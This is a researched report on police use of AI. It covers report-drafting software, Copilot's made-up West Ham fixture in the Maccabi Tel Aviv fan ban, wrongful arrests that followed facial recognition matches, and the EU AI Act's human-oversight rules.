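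This is a fairly good sign for accuracy, since it suggests that officers were reading the drafts. It also suggests that a large time saving is hard to combine with a careful check, because the quickest way to finish a report is to sign the draft unchanged.

Many Manchester officers still believed the software had made them faster. This is a reason for caution about the estimate in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), where officers said a drafting system saved them about 22 minutes per report. In the same evaluation, experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones the system had helped draft, and gave the assisted reports higher marks for terminology. Axon (2024) also found better terminology and coherence in its own study, but a court cannot tell from either quality whether a report is true.

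### Mistakes that survive the edit

Supervisors read reports before approving them, so they might catch what the officer missed. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes a study that tested this with 92 senior officers, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. They assessed reports from a set of 80, 20 of which had started as Draft One drafts.

The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by an estimated margin that would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They still approved both kinds at the same rate.

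These ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to the reader, not how well it matched the events. The researchers also tested several qualities, so one difference was more likely to appear by chance. Still, the study provides no evidence that supervisors will stop a weak AI draft.

In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary piloted software that turned interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the software invented details and that its statements were harder to read than those written by officers. A witness statement is meant to be the victim's own account, so an invented detail could make a truthful victim look unreliable in court.

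Jorgensen and colleagues note that officers are unlikely to remember a whole conversation well enough to correct a transcript. Officers could compare it with the recording, but that would take a long time. Jorgensen and colleagues also ask whether a distressed victim can properly consent, and whether victims know that the software makes mistakes.

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in police drafts and counted how many the officers caught. The nearest evidence is *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a small study of professional journalists who used AI to turn articles into scripts for short news videos. Their scripts contained 14 errors, six of them major, and the AI had introduced nine of the 14. One journalist had left in an odd phrase about "training railings" and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

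The study doesn't show how many AI errors the journalists caught. Police officers also have an advantage over the journalists, because an officer who was at the scene should know whether the man was holding a knife. But that knowledge helps only if officers compare the draft with their memory instead of just checking that it reads well.

The errors that Axon deliberately inserts in drafts may show that an officer has read the text, but not that the officer has made this comparison. A sentence that makes no sense is easy to spot, but EFF gives a more dangerous example, in which a suspect says "yeah" to show that he is listening and the software treats it as agreement or even a confession. Axon also told one police department about a bug that had let officers bypass its safeguards against unread drafts at least three times.

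Reading the draft could also change what the officer remembers. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in police officers, but the pilots who remembered signals that had never appeared give some reason to expect it. Recording a short account before opening the draft would at least preserve the officer's first version, so the ACLU's claim that the problem cannot be solved even in theory seems too pessimistic.

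### Why Axon does not keep the first draft

Keeping the software's draft would make many of these questions easier to answer. Anyone could compare it with the final report and see what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager said the company chose not to store the draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report. This is a fair point about an officer's revisions to their own account, but with Draft One, Axon's software writes the first version. EFF argues that the software's version and the officer's version should count as separate records.

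If the software's first draft isn't saved, a false sentence in the report could be the software's mistake or the officer's lie. This lets a dishonest officer blame the software and leaves an honest one unable to prove that the software wrote the sentence. The camera footage may show that the sentence is false, but not whether the officer or the software wrote it. Running the software again might not settle this either, because it could produce a different draft.

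The audit logs record that an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but not what the officer edited, so they don't fill this gap. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that had used Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name.

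Defendants are in a weaker position than the police, who hold the footage and the logs. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI that analyses police video, someone contesting an AI-generated claim would need to know that AI generated it, which part of the footage it relied on, which version of the model produced it, what the log contained and how often the system made mistakes in similar conditions.

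### Prosecutors and disclosure laws

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance. They wrote in a memo that they had concerns about some of the products on sale but hoped to rely on such reports in future. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, instead suggested that police disclose their use of Draft One in each report.

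EFF described two legislative proposals when it published its investigation in July 2025. Utah's would require police to disclose that AI had generated a report. California's SB 524 would require disclosure and make police keep the first draft as long as the final report. EFF said Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with SB 524.

If a police report discloses that AI helped draft it, a defence lawyer knows to ask which words were the officer's, but can find out only from a saved draft. If every report carries the same notice, readers may stop paying attention to it.

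A ban like King County's protects the officer's account most completely, but it gives up any detail that a recording might add. It also depends on officers admitting that they used AI, since experienced supervisors could not tell when they had.

Small police departments may struggle to judge these products for themselves. About three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and most lack staff with expertise in AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

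### The West Ham match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended barring supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. The recommendation went to a safety advisory group that the city council had convened for the event.

The force had reason to be concerned. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, the force had intelligence in early September that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". It at first planned to let the away fans attend, but changed its mind after speaking to Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

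Officers briefed the advisory group on 7 October. Three days later, a commander sent its chair a letter with several false statements about Amsterdam. The group decided on 16 October that Maccabi fans should get no tickets. After public criticism, the chair asked the force for a written report so the group could reconsider the question on 24 October.

That report repeated the false statements and added others. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated them. The table draws on Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*.

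| What the force reported | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mentioned one assault on one driver |
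| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

The West Ham match came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee says some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but doesn't specify which. The figure of 5,000 officers was a human mistake. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called it a "professional assumption", and Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris.

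The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the paper for the meeting eight days later. The false claims about Amsterdam are harder to rule out as a cause. The force did not repeat them at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke points out that they would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

### Copilot's error and the force's

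Copilot produced a false claim that Maccabi had played West Ham. Somebody put it into the report, and the force's most senior leaders approved the report without noticing the error. The police should have caught it, because anyone could have looked up Maccabi's past fixtures.

The force had not authorised the use of Copilot. It was still considering whether to allow AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a record of a Commons debate. The force also bypassed its own intelligence checks. Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

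Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments. The Home Secretary told the Commons that officers had spoken to Dutch police but not to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A force looking for evidence on both sides would have had more reason to question the claims about Amsterdam, whatever their source.

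The force had reached its preferred answer before it wrote the report of 24 October. Copilot therefore supplied some of the material the police used to defend the decision, but did not make the decision for them. Once someone had copied that material into the report, the advisory group could not distinguish it from information supplied by Dutch police.

The group could have challenged the claims, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The Home Affairs Committee criticises the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, which gave the force a chance to "further harden their evidence".

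Guildford then gave MPs two wrong explanations for the match. In December he blamed "social media scraping", and in January he said that the force did not use AI and had found the match through Google. He later wrote to correct this and apologise. MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But they criticised him for not finding out when others in the force already knew.

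Guildford retired in January 2026. The force's acting chief constable apologised to members of the local Jewish community, whom the force had failed to consult before recommending the ban. Neither the MPs nor Cooke found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

In August the IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, said that Guildford and two others, a senior officer and a staff member, may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to make sure the report received enough scrutiny. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer, but it is examining the people who approved the report as well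 as the person who ran the search.

### A detective's reasons

In October 2026 the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct with AI without realising it, because they did not know what their force allowed. It wants every force to have a clear policy and to train staff in how to use AI as well as what it is.

A second investigation concerns a detective in Derbyshire, where the force authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information. According to the IOPC, the detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions. It is also investigating whether the detective entered sensitive case data, which the force had prohibited.

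A detective can legitimately use a text generator to polish an explanation of a decision. If the detective asks the software to supply the explanation, the file will still contain a decision, a name and a set of reasons. A supervisor could check all three without discovering that the detective never held those reasons.

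## Who answers when an AI match leads to a wrongful arrest?

Cities or police forces have paid compensation in some of the known cases, but the agencies involved often blame one another. Courts have differed on whether individual officers are liable. Ordinary checks, such as finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime, would have prevented many of these arrests. Most of the details come from lawyers for the people arrested, so they are allegations unless a court or a police force has accepted them.

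### Kimberlee Williams, who had never been to Maryland

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at several bank branches in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for it. The ACLU of Maryland, which wrote to three police departments on her behalf in April 2026, and Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, describe how police came to suspect her:

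1. A bank investigator sent a picture of the fraudster to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators.
2. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.
3. The bank investigator told a Montgomery County detective that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how.
4. The detective compared the fraudster's picture with an older photograph of Williams and thought they showed the same person.
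5. The detective applied for an arrest warrant. The application said that Williams had been "identified" and that the detective had confirmed this, but did not mention the face search.
6. The bank investigator told police in two other counties that the fraudster had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in Montgomery County. They brought charges too.

The detective could have stopped the error at the third step by asking who had run the search, how good the picture was and who else was on the candidate list. At the fourth step, any of the detectives could have checked where Williams was. Location-tagged social media posts would have shown that her family spent Christmas in Oklahoma. One of the frauds also involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and nobody followed it up. The judge had less chance to intervene, because the application hid the fact that most needed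 questioning.

Three police departments came to suspect Williams, all because of one search by a stranger on an email list, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it might seem. The Supreme Court's decision in *Hensley* lets one department rely on another's suspicion if the department that first suspected the person had good grounds. Here, that department had only a bank's account of what the stranger had found.

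Williams learned of the warrant in June 2021, when guards at a military base checked her identity while she was helping her daughter deliver food. She spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail and more than three months in a Montgomery County jail. Prosecutors there dropped their charges in October. The other two counties were relying on the same match and should then have reexamined their cases, but they held her for another two months.

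### Robert Dillon, "a 93% match"

On 2 November 2023, at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The table is based on the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which sets out Dillon's allegations against the city, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers.

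| Step | What the complaint alleges | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Footage, 3 November | An officer photographed the restaurant's screen with a phone, which produced a blurred, shadowy picture of a face turned partly away | Obtain the original video |
| Face search, 15 December | A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported "a 93% match on facial features" and said nothing of other candidates | Reject the picture, or explain that the result was only a lead |
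| Phone call, the same day | Dillon told the investigator that he had never been to the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose | Look for the scar in the footage |
| Line-up, 10 January | The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was 100% sure | Ask how he could be a regular customer |
| Number plates, 12 January | Plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime | Look for other evidence of where he was |
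| Warrant, 31 July and 1 August | The application described the match and the line-up, but left out the phone call and the plate search | Ask what else the police knew |

The plate search does not prove Dillon's innocence, because he could have travelled in somebody else's car or avoided the readers. But the investigator had asked for the search and would presumably have told the judge if it had found one of the vehicles.

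The manager had not seen everything that happened between the man and the girl, but she said she knew him as a regular customer. If so, he almost certainly did not live 300 miles away. The warrant application used her identification but left out her reason for recognising him.

According to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, the police have disputed part of this account, saying that two witnesses picked out Dillon, while the complaint mentions only the manager. A second identification would make the investigator's belief easier to understand, but it would not explain why the judge never heard about Dillon's denial.

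A deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him on 26 August 2024. When Dillon and his wife protested, the deputy replied that it was "all Jacksonville". Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later.

### How a line-up repeats the match

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The fillers are there to expose mistakes. Suppose a neighbour has named an innocent man. He probably looks no more like the criminal than the fillers do, so a witness who picks the closest face will often pick a filler, and the police will know that something is wrong.

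A face search undermines this protection. The software selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage. According to the complaint, the fillers resembled Dillon, so they probably looked less like the man in the footage than he did. A witness trying to remember that man would be inclined to pick Dillon even though he was innocent.

We can measure how much an identification should count by dividing two probabilities:

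strength = (chance that the witness picks the suspect if guilty) ÷ (chance that the witness picks the suspect if innocent)

Suppose that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent man named by a neighbour 10% of the time, the strength is 6. If they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it is only 1.2. If a detective initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely, an identification would raise the chance of guilt to 86% in the first case and 55% in the second. These percentages are invented, but they show why the same words from a witness can be good evidence in one case and nearly worthless in another.

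The complaint says the manager's choice "merely repeats" the match. This is slightly too strong, because a witness who knows the criminal well might notice that the lookalike is someone else. But the manager said she knew the criminal, and she was still certain about the wrong person.

Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police arrested after a line-up contaminated in this way. In other cases, including Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs, which has the same weakness.

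### Alvi Choudhury and the burglary in Milton Keynes

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Facial recognition software had matched him with footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he says he had never visited. Wilding and Booth describe what followed in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

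The first failure dates from 2021, when police wrongly arrested Choudhury after someone attacked him on a night out. They took no further action but kept his photograph. If they had deleted it, the search of the national database could not have returned it.

Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, then compared the pictures and decided they matched. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the police photograph was more than four years old. It showed Choudhury in his early twenties, when he may have looked more like the burglar than he does now, and this may help explain the mistake. Investigators could have looked for a recent picture, or asked what connected a man in Southampton with a house in Milton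 Keynes.

The officers who came to the door were from another force, Hampshire. Choudhury offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody. He waited hours for Thames Valley officers to arrive and question him. He says they told him they had known he was not the burglar after looking at the footage and his picture. The police released him at two in the morning, after almost ten hours.

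Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of privacy, data protection and equality law. The case may test whether, under the rule in *O'Hara*, another force's opinion that two faces look alike gives officers reasonable grounds to suspect someone who lives so far away.

South Wales Police has already paid damages in a different case. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that the force wrongly arrested a Black man who had appeared 32nd on a candidate list for a stalking suspect. Somebody apparently passed over 31 faces that the software had ranked higher and chose an innocent man, so the error was at least partly a failure of human judgment.

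### What police skipped in eight cases

In January 2025 the Washington Post published a review of eight wrongful arrests in the United States. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, summarises what police had failed to do:

| Failure | Cases, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Did not check the suspect's alibi | 6 |
| Did not collect key evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
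| Ignored evidence that contradicted the match | 2 |

Some of the physical differences were obvious. According to Yu and Wessler, New York police arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

The review is good evidence that basic enquiries would have exposed many of these errors. It can't show how often police skip those enquiries, because when a detective checks an alibi and drops the suspect, there is no arrest and usually no news story. The newspaper found that the practice was not confined to these eight cases, since 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people based on a face match without other evidence.

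### Fifteen people, and the ones nobody counts

As of April 2026, the ACLU had counted 14 people wrongly arrested in the United States because of an incorrect face match. The count had reached 15 by June, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The person added appears to be Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a stolen car in Jacksonville.

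At least one more case seems to belong on the list. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank at the time, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Whether other cases count depends on the definition of a wrong match. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a supermarket manager named Nick, whom Jacksonville deputies accused of soliciting a child online. The offender had sent an undercover officer photographs of Nick, and the software seems to have identified him correctly. A list of incorrect matches would leave him out, even though police arrested an innocent man by relying on the match alone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident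 896* also includes Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days and who is not on the ACLU's list.

We can't calculate an error rate from these totals without knowing how many arrests followed a face search and how many of those were wrong. Neither number is available for the United States, where most police departments don't have to report their searches and few keep good records, according to Lazzaro.

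The known cases are probably also unusual. At least five of the 15 people lived far from the crime, which made their innocence easier to prove. Richardson's lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*. An innocent person who lives three streets from a burglary and was asleep at the time would have no such evidence, and might plead guilty to get a shorter sentence.

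Other cases stay hidden because police do not disclose the search. They regard a match as a lead rather than evidence, so they often leave it out of court papers, and prosecutors are not generally required to mention it. Calling a match "only a lead" is meant to keep officers from relying on it too much, but it can also make it harder for the defence to find out how much they did.

The ACLU of Ohio describes a case from Cleveland. After a killing in February 2024, police sent shop footage to a state intelligence unit, whose face search returned several people. Police settled on one of them, a man named Tolbert, then applied for a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the face search. The case doesn't show that the match was wrong, but a judge who didn't know about the search could not ask about the other people it returned.

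Choudhury found out about the software a week after his arrest, and only because he had complained. Two solicitors told Wilding that they were working on further British claims, but someone who doesn't know that a face search was involved has no reason to bring a claim.

### The same match in Fargo and West Fargo

A case from North Dakota shows how much depends on the police who receive a match. In 2025 a woman used false documents to defraud banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo. Clearview AI software licensed to the West Fargo police matched her with Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

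West Fargo's police declined to bring charges because nobody had confirmed the match, according to *Американка прекара 108 дни в затвора заради погрешно лицево разпознаване с AI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa about the lawsuit Lipps filed in September 2026. Fargo's police allegedly treated the match as a positive identification. Federal marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until December, when bank records showed she had been in Tennessee. In March 2026 Fargo admitted its police had made mistakes.

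The West Fargo officers may have had other reasons for caution that the lawsuit leaves out. But two forces had the same match and only one pursued an arrest, so the software alone cannot explain the arrest. This supports the claim that careful police can use these tools safely, and makes it harder for less careful police to blame the tool.

### Officers, cities and software companies in court

Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, American officers are personally liable only if they broke a rule that was already clearly established. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to grant the detective in Osorio's case this immunity at that stage. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

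The judge also found good reason to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. An officer may therefore have to answer for omissions from the warrant application as well as for trusting the match. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective, who denies wrongdoing, is liable.

By contrast, a judge dismissed Woodruff's claim against the officer, despite calling her arrest and ten hours in jail "troubling for many reasons," according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). A witness had picked Woodruff from a line-up, while Osorio says that the detective in the other case had only the match. If courts accept a line-up as corroboration, it can protect an officer from liability even when it adds little to the evidence.

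Cities and police departments have paid more often. Detroit settled with Robert Williams, another man on the ACLU's list, for $300,000, and a Louisiana police department agreed to pay $200,000 to a man it had wrongly jailed. Settlements compensate the person arrested but don't necessarily establish who made the mistake.

In Dillon's case, each agency has pointed to another. Jacksonville Beach's police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant was "solely" the prosecutors'. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office had supplied the 93% figure, said he would throw out any officer who offered a face match as probable cause. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the database, said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause on that basis. Each statement is defensible on its own, but the Jacksonville sheriff's office had allegedly sent the match without a warning,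 and the prosecutors had only the file the police gave them.

No one later in the process made up for the weak investigation in Nick's case, either. The Florida Trib found that a judge had signed the warrant and prosecutors had advanced the charges despite obvious gaps in the evidence. The ordeal cost Nick's family $45,000, and for a time a court made him live apart from his children.

Software companies have mostly stayed out of these disputes. The defendants in Dillon's and Lipps's lawsuits are officers and public bodies. Clearview requires its customers to treat a match as a possible lead, so it can say that an officer who made an arrest without corroboration misused the product. That answer is reasonable when the officer ignored a clear warning, but less convincing when the product makes a similarity score look like a probability.

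### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe the position of the person nearest to an automated system when it fails, who takes the blame even if they had little control over it. The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

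The closest example among these arrests is from Reno, Nevada. In September 2023, a casino's cameras matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. A newly qualified police officer arrested Killinger for trespassing. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer testified in January 2026 that he took "full responsibility" and that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration.

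But the officer had phoned a sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so they could check Killinger's fingerprints. The police department had no policy on facial recognition, although it regularly acted on the casino's matches. The officer also did not control the casino's software. A former guard there has sworn that up to half of its alerts were wrong, while the casino's security director said about 10% were, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. If the officer takes all the blame, neither the sergeant nor the department has to explain any of this. Killinger's lawyers have asked the court to hold the city liable for failing to train its officers. The casino has already settled with Killinger.

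The officer still had more control over the arrest than the term "crumple zone" implies. Killinger was carrying a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the licensing department. The software did not force him to prefer that theory to the simpler one that the match was wrong. He shares the blame with the people who taught him to trust the alert.

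The department seems to have been reluctant to find out more. A detective who reviewed the arrest concluded it was wrongful, and court records show she was ordered not to write a report saying so.

Written rules can set officers up to take the blame for the software's mistakes. Jacksonville Beach's policy required officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", not solely on the search results. According to Dillon's complaint, it didn't specify what evidence they needed or warn them that a line-up might repeat the software's mistake. An officer could think a line-up satisfied the policy, and the department could later say the officer should have known better.

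### "Own visual assessment"

The opposite risk is that an officer escapes blame because of the machine. Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Yet the force denied that the arrest was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling, because the investigators had made their "own visual assessment" that he matched the burglar.

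Both statements can be true. The software may have suggested an innocent man partly because it makes more errors with Asian faces, and the investigators may then have sincerely thought he was the burglar. But in that case the human check failed to correct the software's bias, although the police had said it would. The force is defending the arrest on the grounds that investigators checked the match, even though they reached the wrong answer.

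We also learn little about the investigators' reasons from a visual assessment. They could have explained which features they compared, how they allowed for the age of the photograph and why the distance didn't make them doubt the match, but the force's public statement includes none of this. The earlier test was whether an officer would have acted differently had the output been wrong. It is easy to apply here because the output was wrong and the investigators still asked for the arrest.

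The force apologised for the distress it had caused, but an officer told Choudhury that the case did not need to be raised for "wider organisational learning" because facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level. The national inspection looked at how police check matches in general, but it was not set up to show these investigators why they had mistaken Choudhury for somebody else.

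## Which laws and working rules make officers judge for themselves?

Most laws on police AI require a person to take part in the decision, but few specify what that person has to do. The clearest change in police behaviour was in Detroit, where a legal settlement limited what officers could do with a face match and searches fell by 91% in two years. There is less evidence on rules meant to improve each check, and most of it comes from people who aren't police officers.

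### A law that names automation bias

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk, including many police tools. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject the output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026.

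In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) know of no EU law before the Act that names a cognitive bias, but they doubt that naming it will be enough. The Act requires only awareness of the bias, so a supplier might think it had complied by putting a warning in the manual. An operator can know about automation bias and still accept a lookalike as a match at the end of a long shift. They argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 demands effective oversight.

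The duty also falls on the supplier, which has little control over the operators' working day. The supplier can redesign the screen, but the police force decides how many searches each operator handles. Article 26 requires police forces to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

A regulator would struggle to prove that the bias had caused a particular mistake, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. Proof usually requires many decisions and knowledge of what the right ones would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could, for example, check how long each decision took. The bias should be easier to prove with face matches than with risk scores, since police can often establish later whether they had the right person.

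People can also overcorrect by distrusting a machine that is usually right. An operator who rejected every face match would never cause a wrongful arrest, but would never help to catch a burglar either. The Act names only the opposite tendency, to trust a machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to reject outputs.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on the bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement directly might be best, but because of the cost, they doubt legislators will require it for every high-risk system. The cost is easier to justify for tools whose output can lead to someone being jailed.

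### Two checks and an exception for the police

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government can therefore exempt its police, although a wrong match can do more harm in policing than almost anywhere else.

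The rule is also easy to satisfy. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and says automatic log entries could be enough to record the two checks. A British search already involves an operator and an investigator, so it could probably meet this standard unchanged. The Act requires the checks to be separate, but does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer.

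The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out further duties for police who search stored images:

- They may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match.
- They must seek authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.
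- They must record each use in the police file, show it to regulators on request and report on their searches every year.

The exception for first identifications would probably cover the most familiar kind of search, in which police try to identify an unknown burglar from a picture. The duty to record the search is more useful. Police in Cleveland asked a judge for a warrant without mentioning their face search, and Choudhury learned of the search in his case only after he complained. The Act gives regulators, but not defendants, access to the record, though a defence lawyer who obtained the police file would at least see that a search had been made.

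The ban on decisions based "solely" on a match may achieve little, because police can reply that an officer also compared the photographs. The EU's highest court read similar wording more strictly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender's final choice depended decisively on it, even when an employee could choose differently. The case concerned general data protection law, which does not cover police investigations. If courts applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, they would ask how much the match contributed to an arrest instead of whether an officer had approved it.

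### Banned predictions and restricted cameras

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including police use of it to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the ban does not cover forecasts about places as long as they do not profile individuals. The ban also does not cover tools that support an officer's own assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment rests on objective and verifiable facts.

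A tool that scored teenagers only on their family background and address would therefore be illegal. Adding one trivial fact should not make it legal, since the European Commission's guidelines require the other information to be real, substantial and meaningful. The officer's assessment must be meaningful too, so a tool's legality can depend on whether the officer is really exercising judgment.

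The guide also describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the Dutch justice ministry told the service to adjust or stop using it. An officer reviewing one case at a time could not have discovered this error rate.

The Act also restricts live facial recognition in public places. One permitted purpose is to find a suspect in a listed serious offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows that police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. A judge or an independent authority should approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*.

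London's use of the technology would be hard to fit within these limits, because its watchlists also include people who aren't suspected of serious offences. The limits should reduce the number of alerts and give someone outside the police a chance to refuse, but they don't make an officer better at judging an alert. The bans became enforceable in August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

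### The long wait for the high-risk rules

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 are not yet in force. They were due to apply to police tools from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that should supervise the rules.

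| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for law enforcement and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for certain older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The 2027 and 2028 dates come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, no system legally counts as high-risk until the relevant chapter applies.

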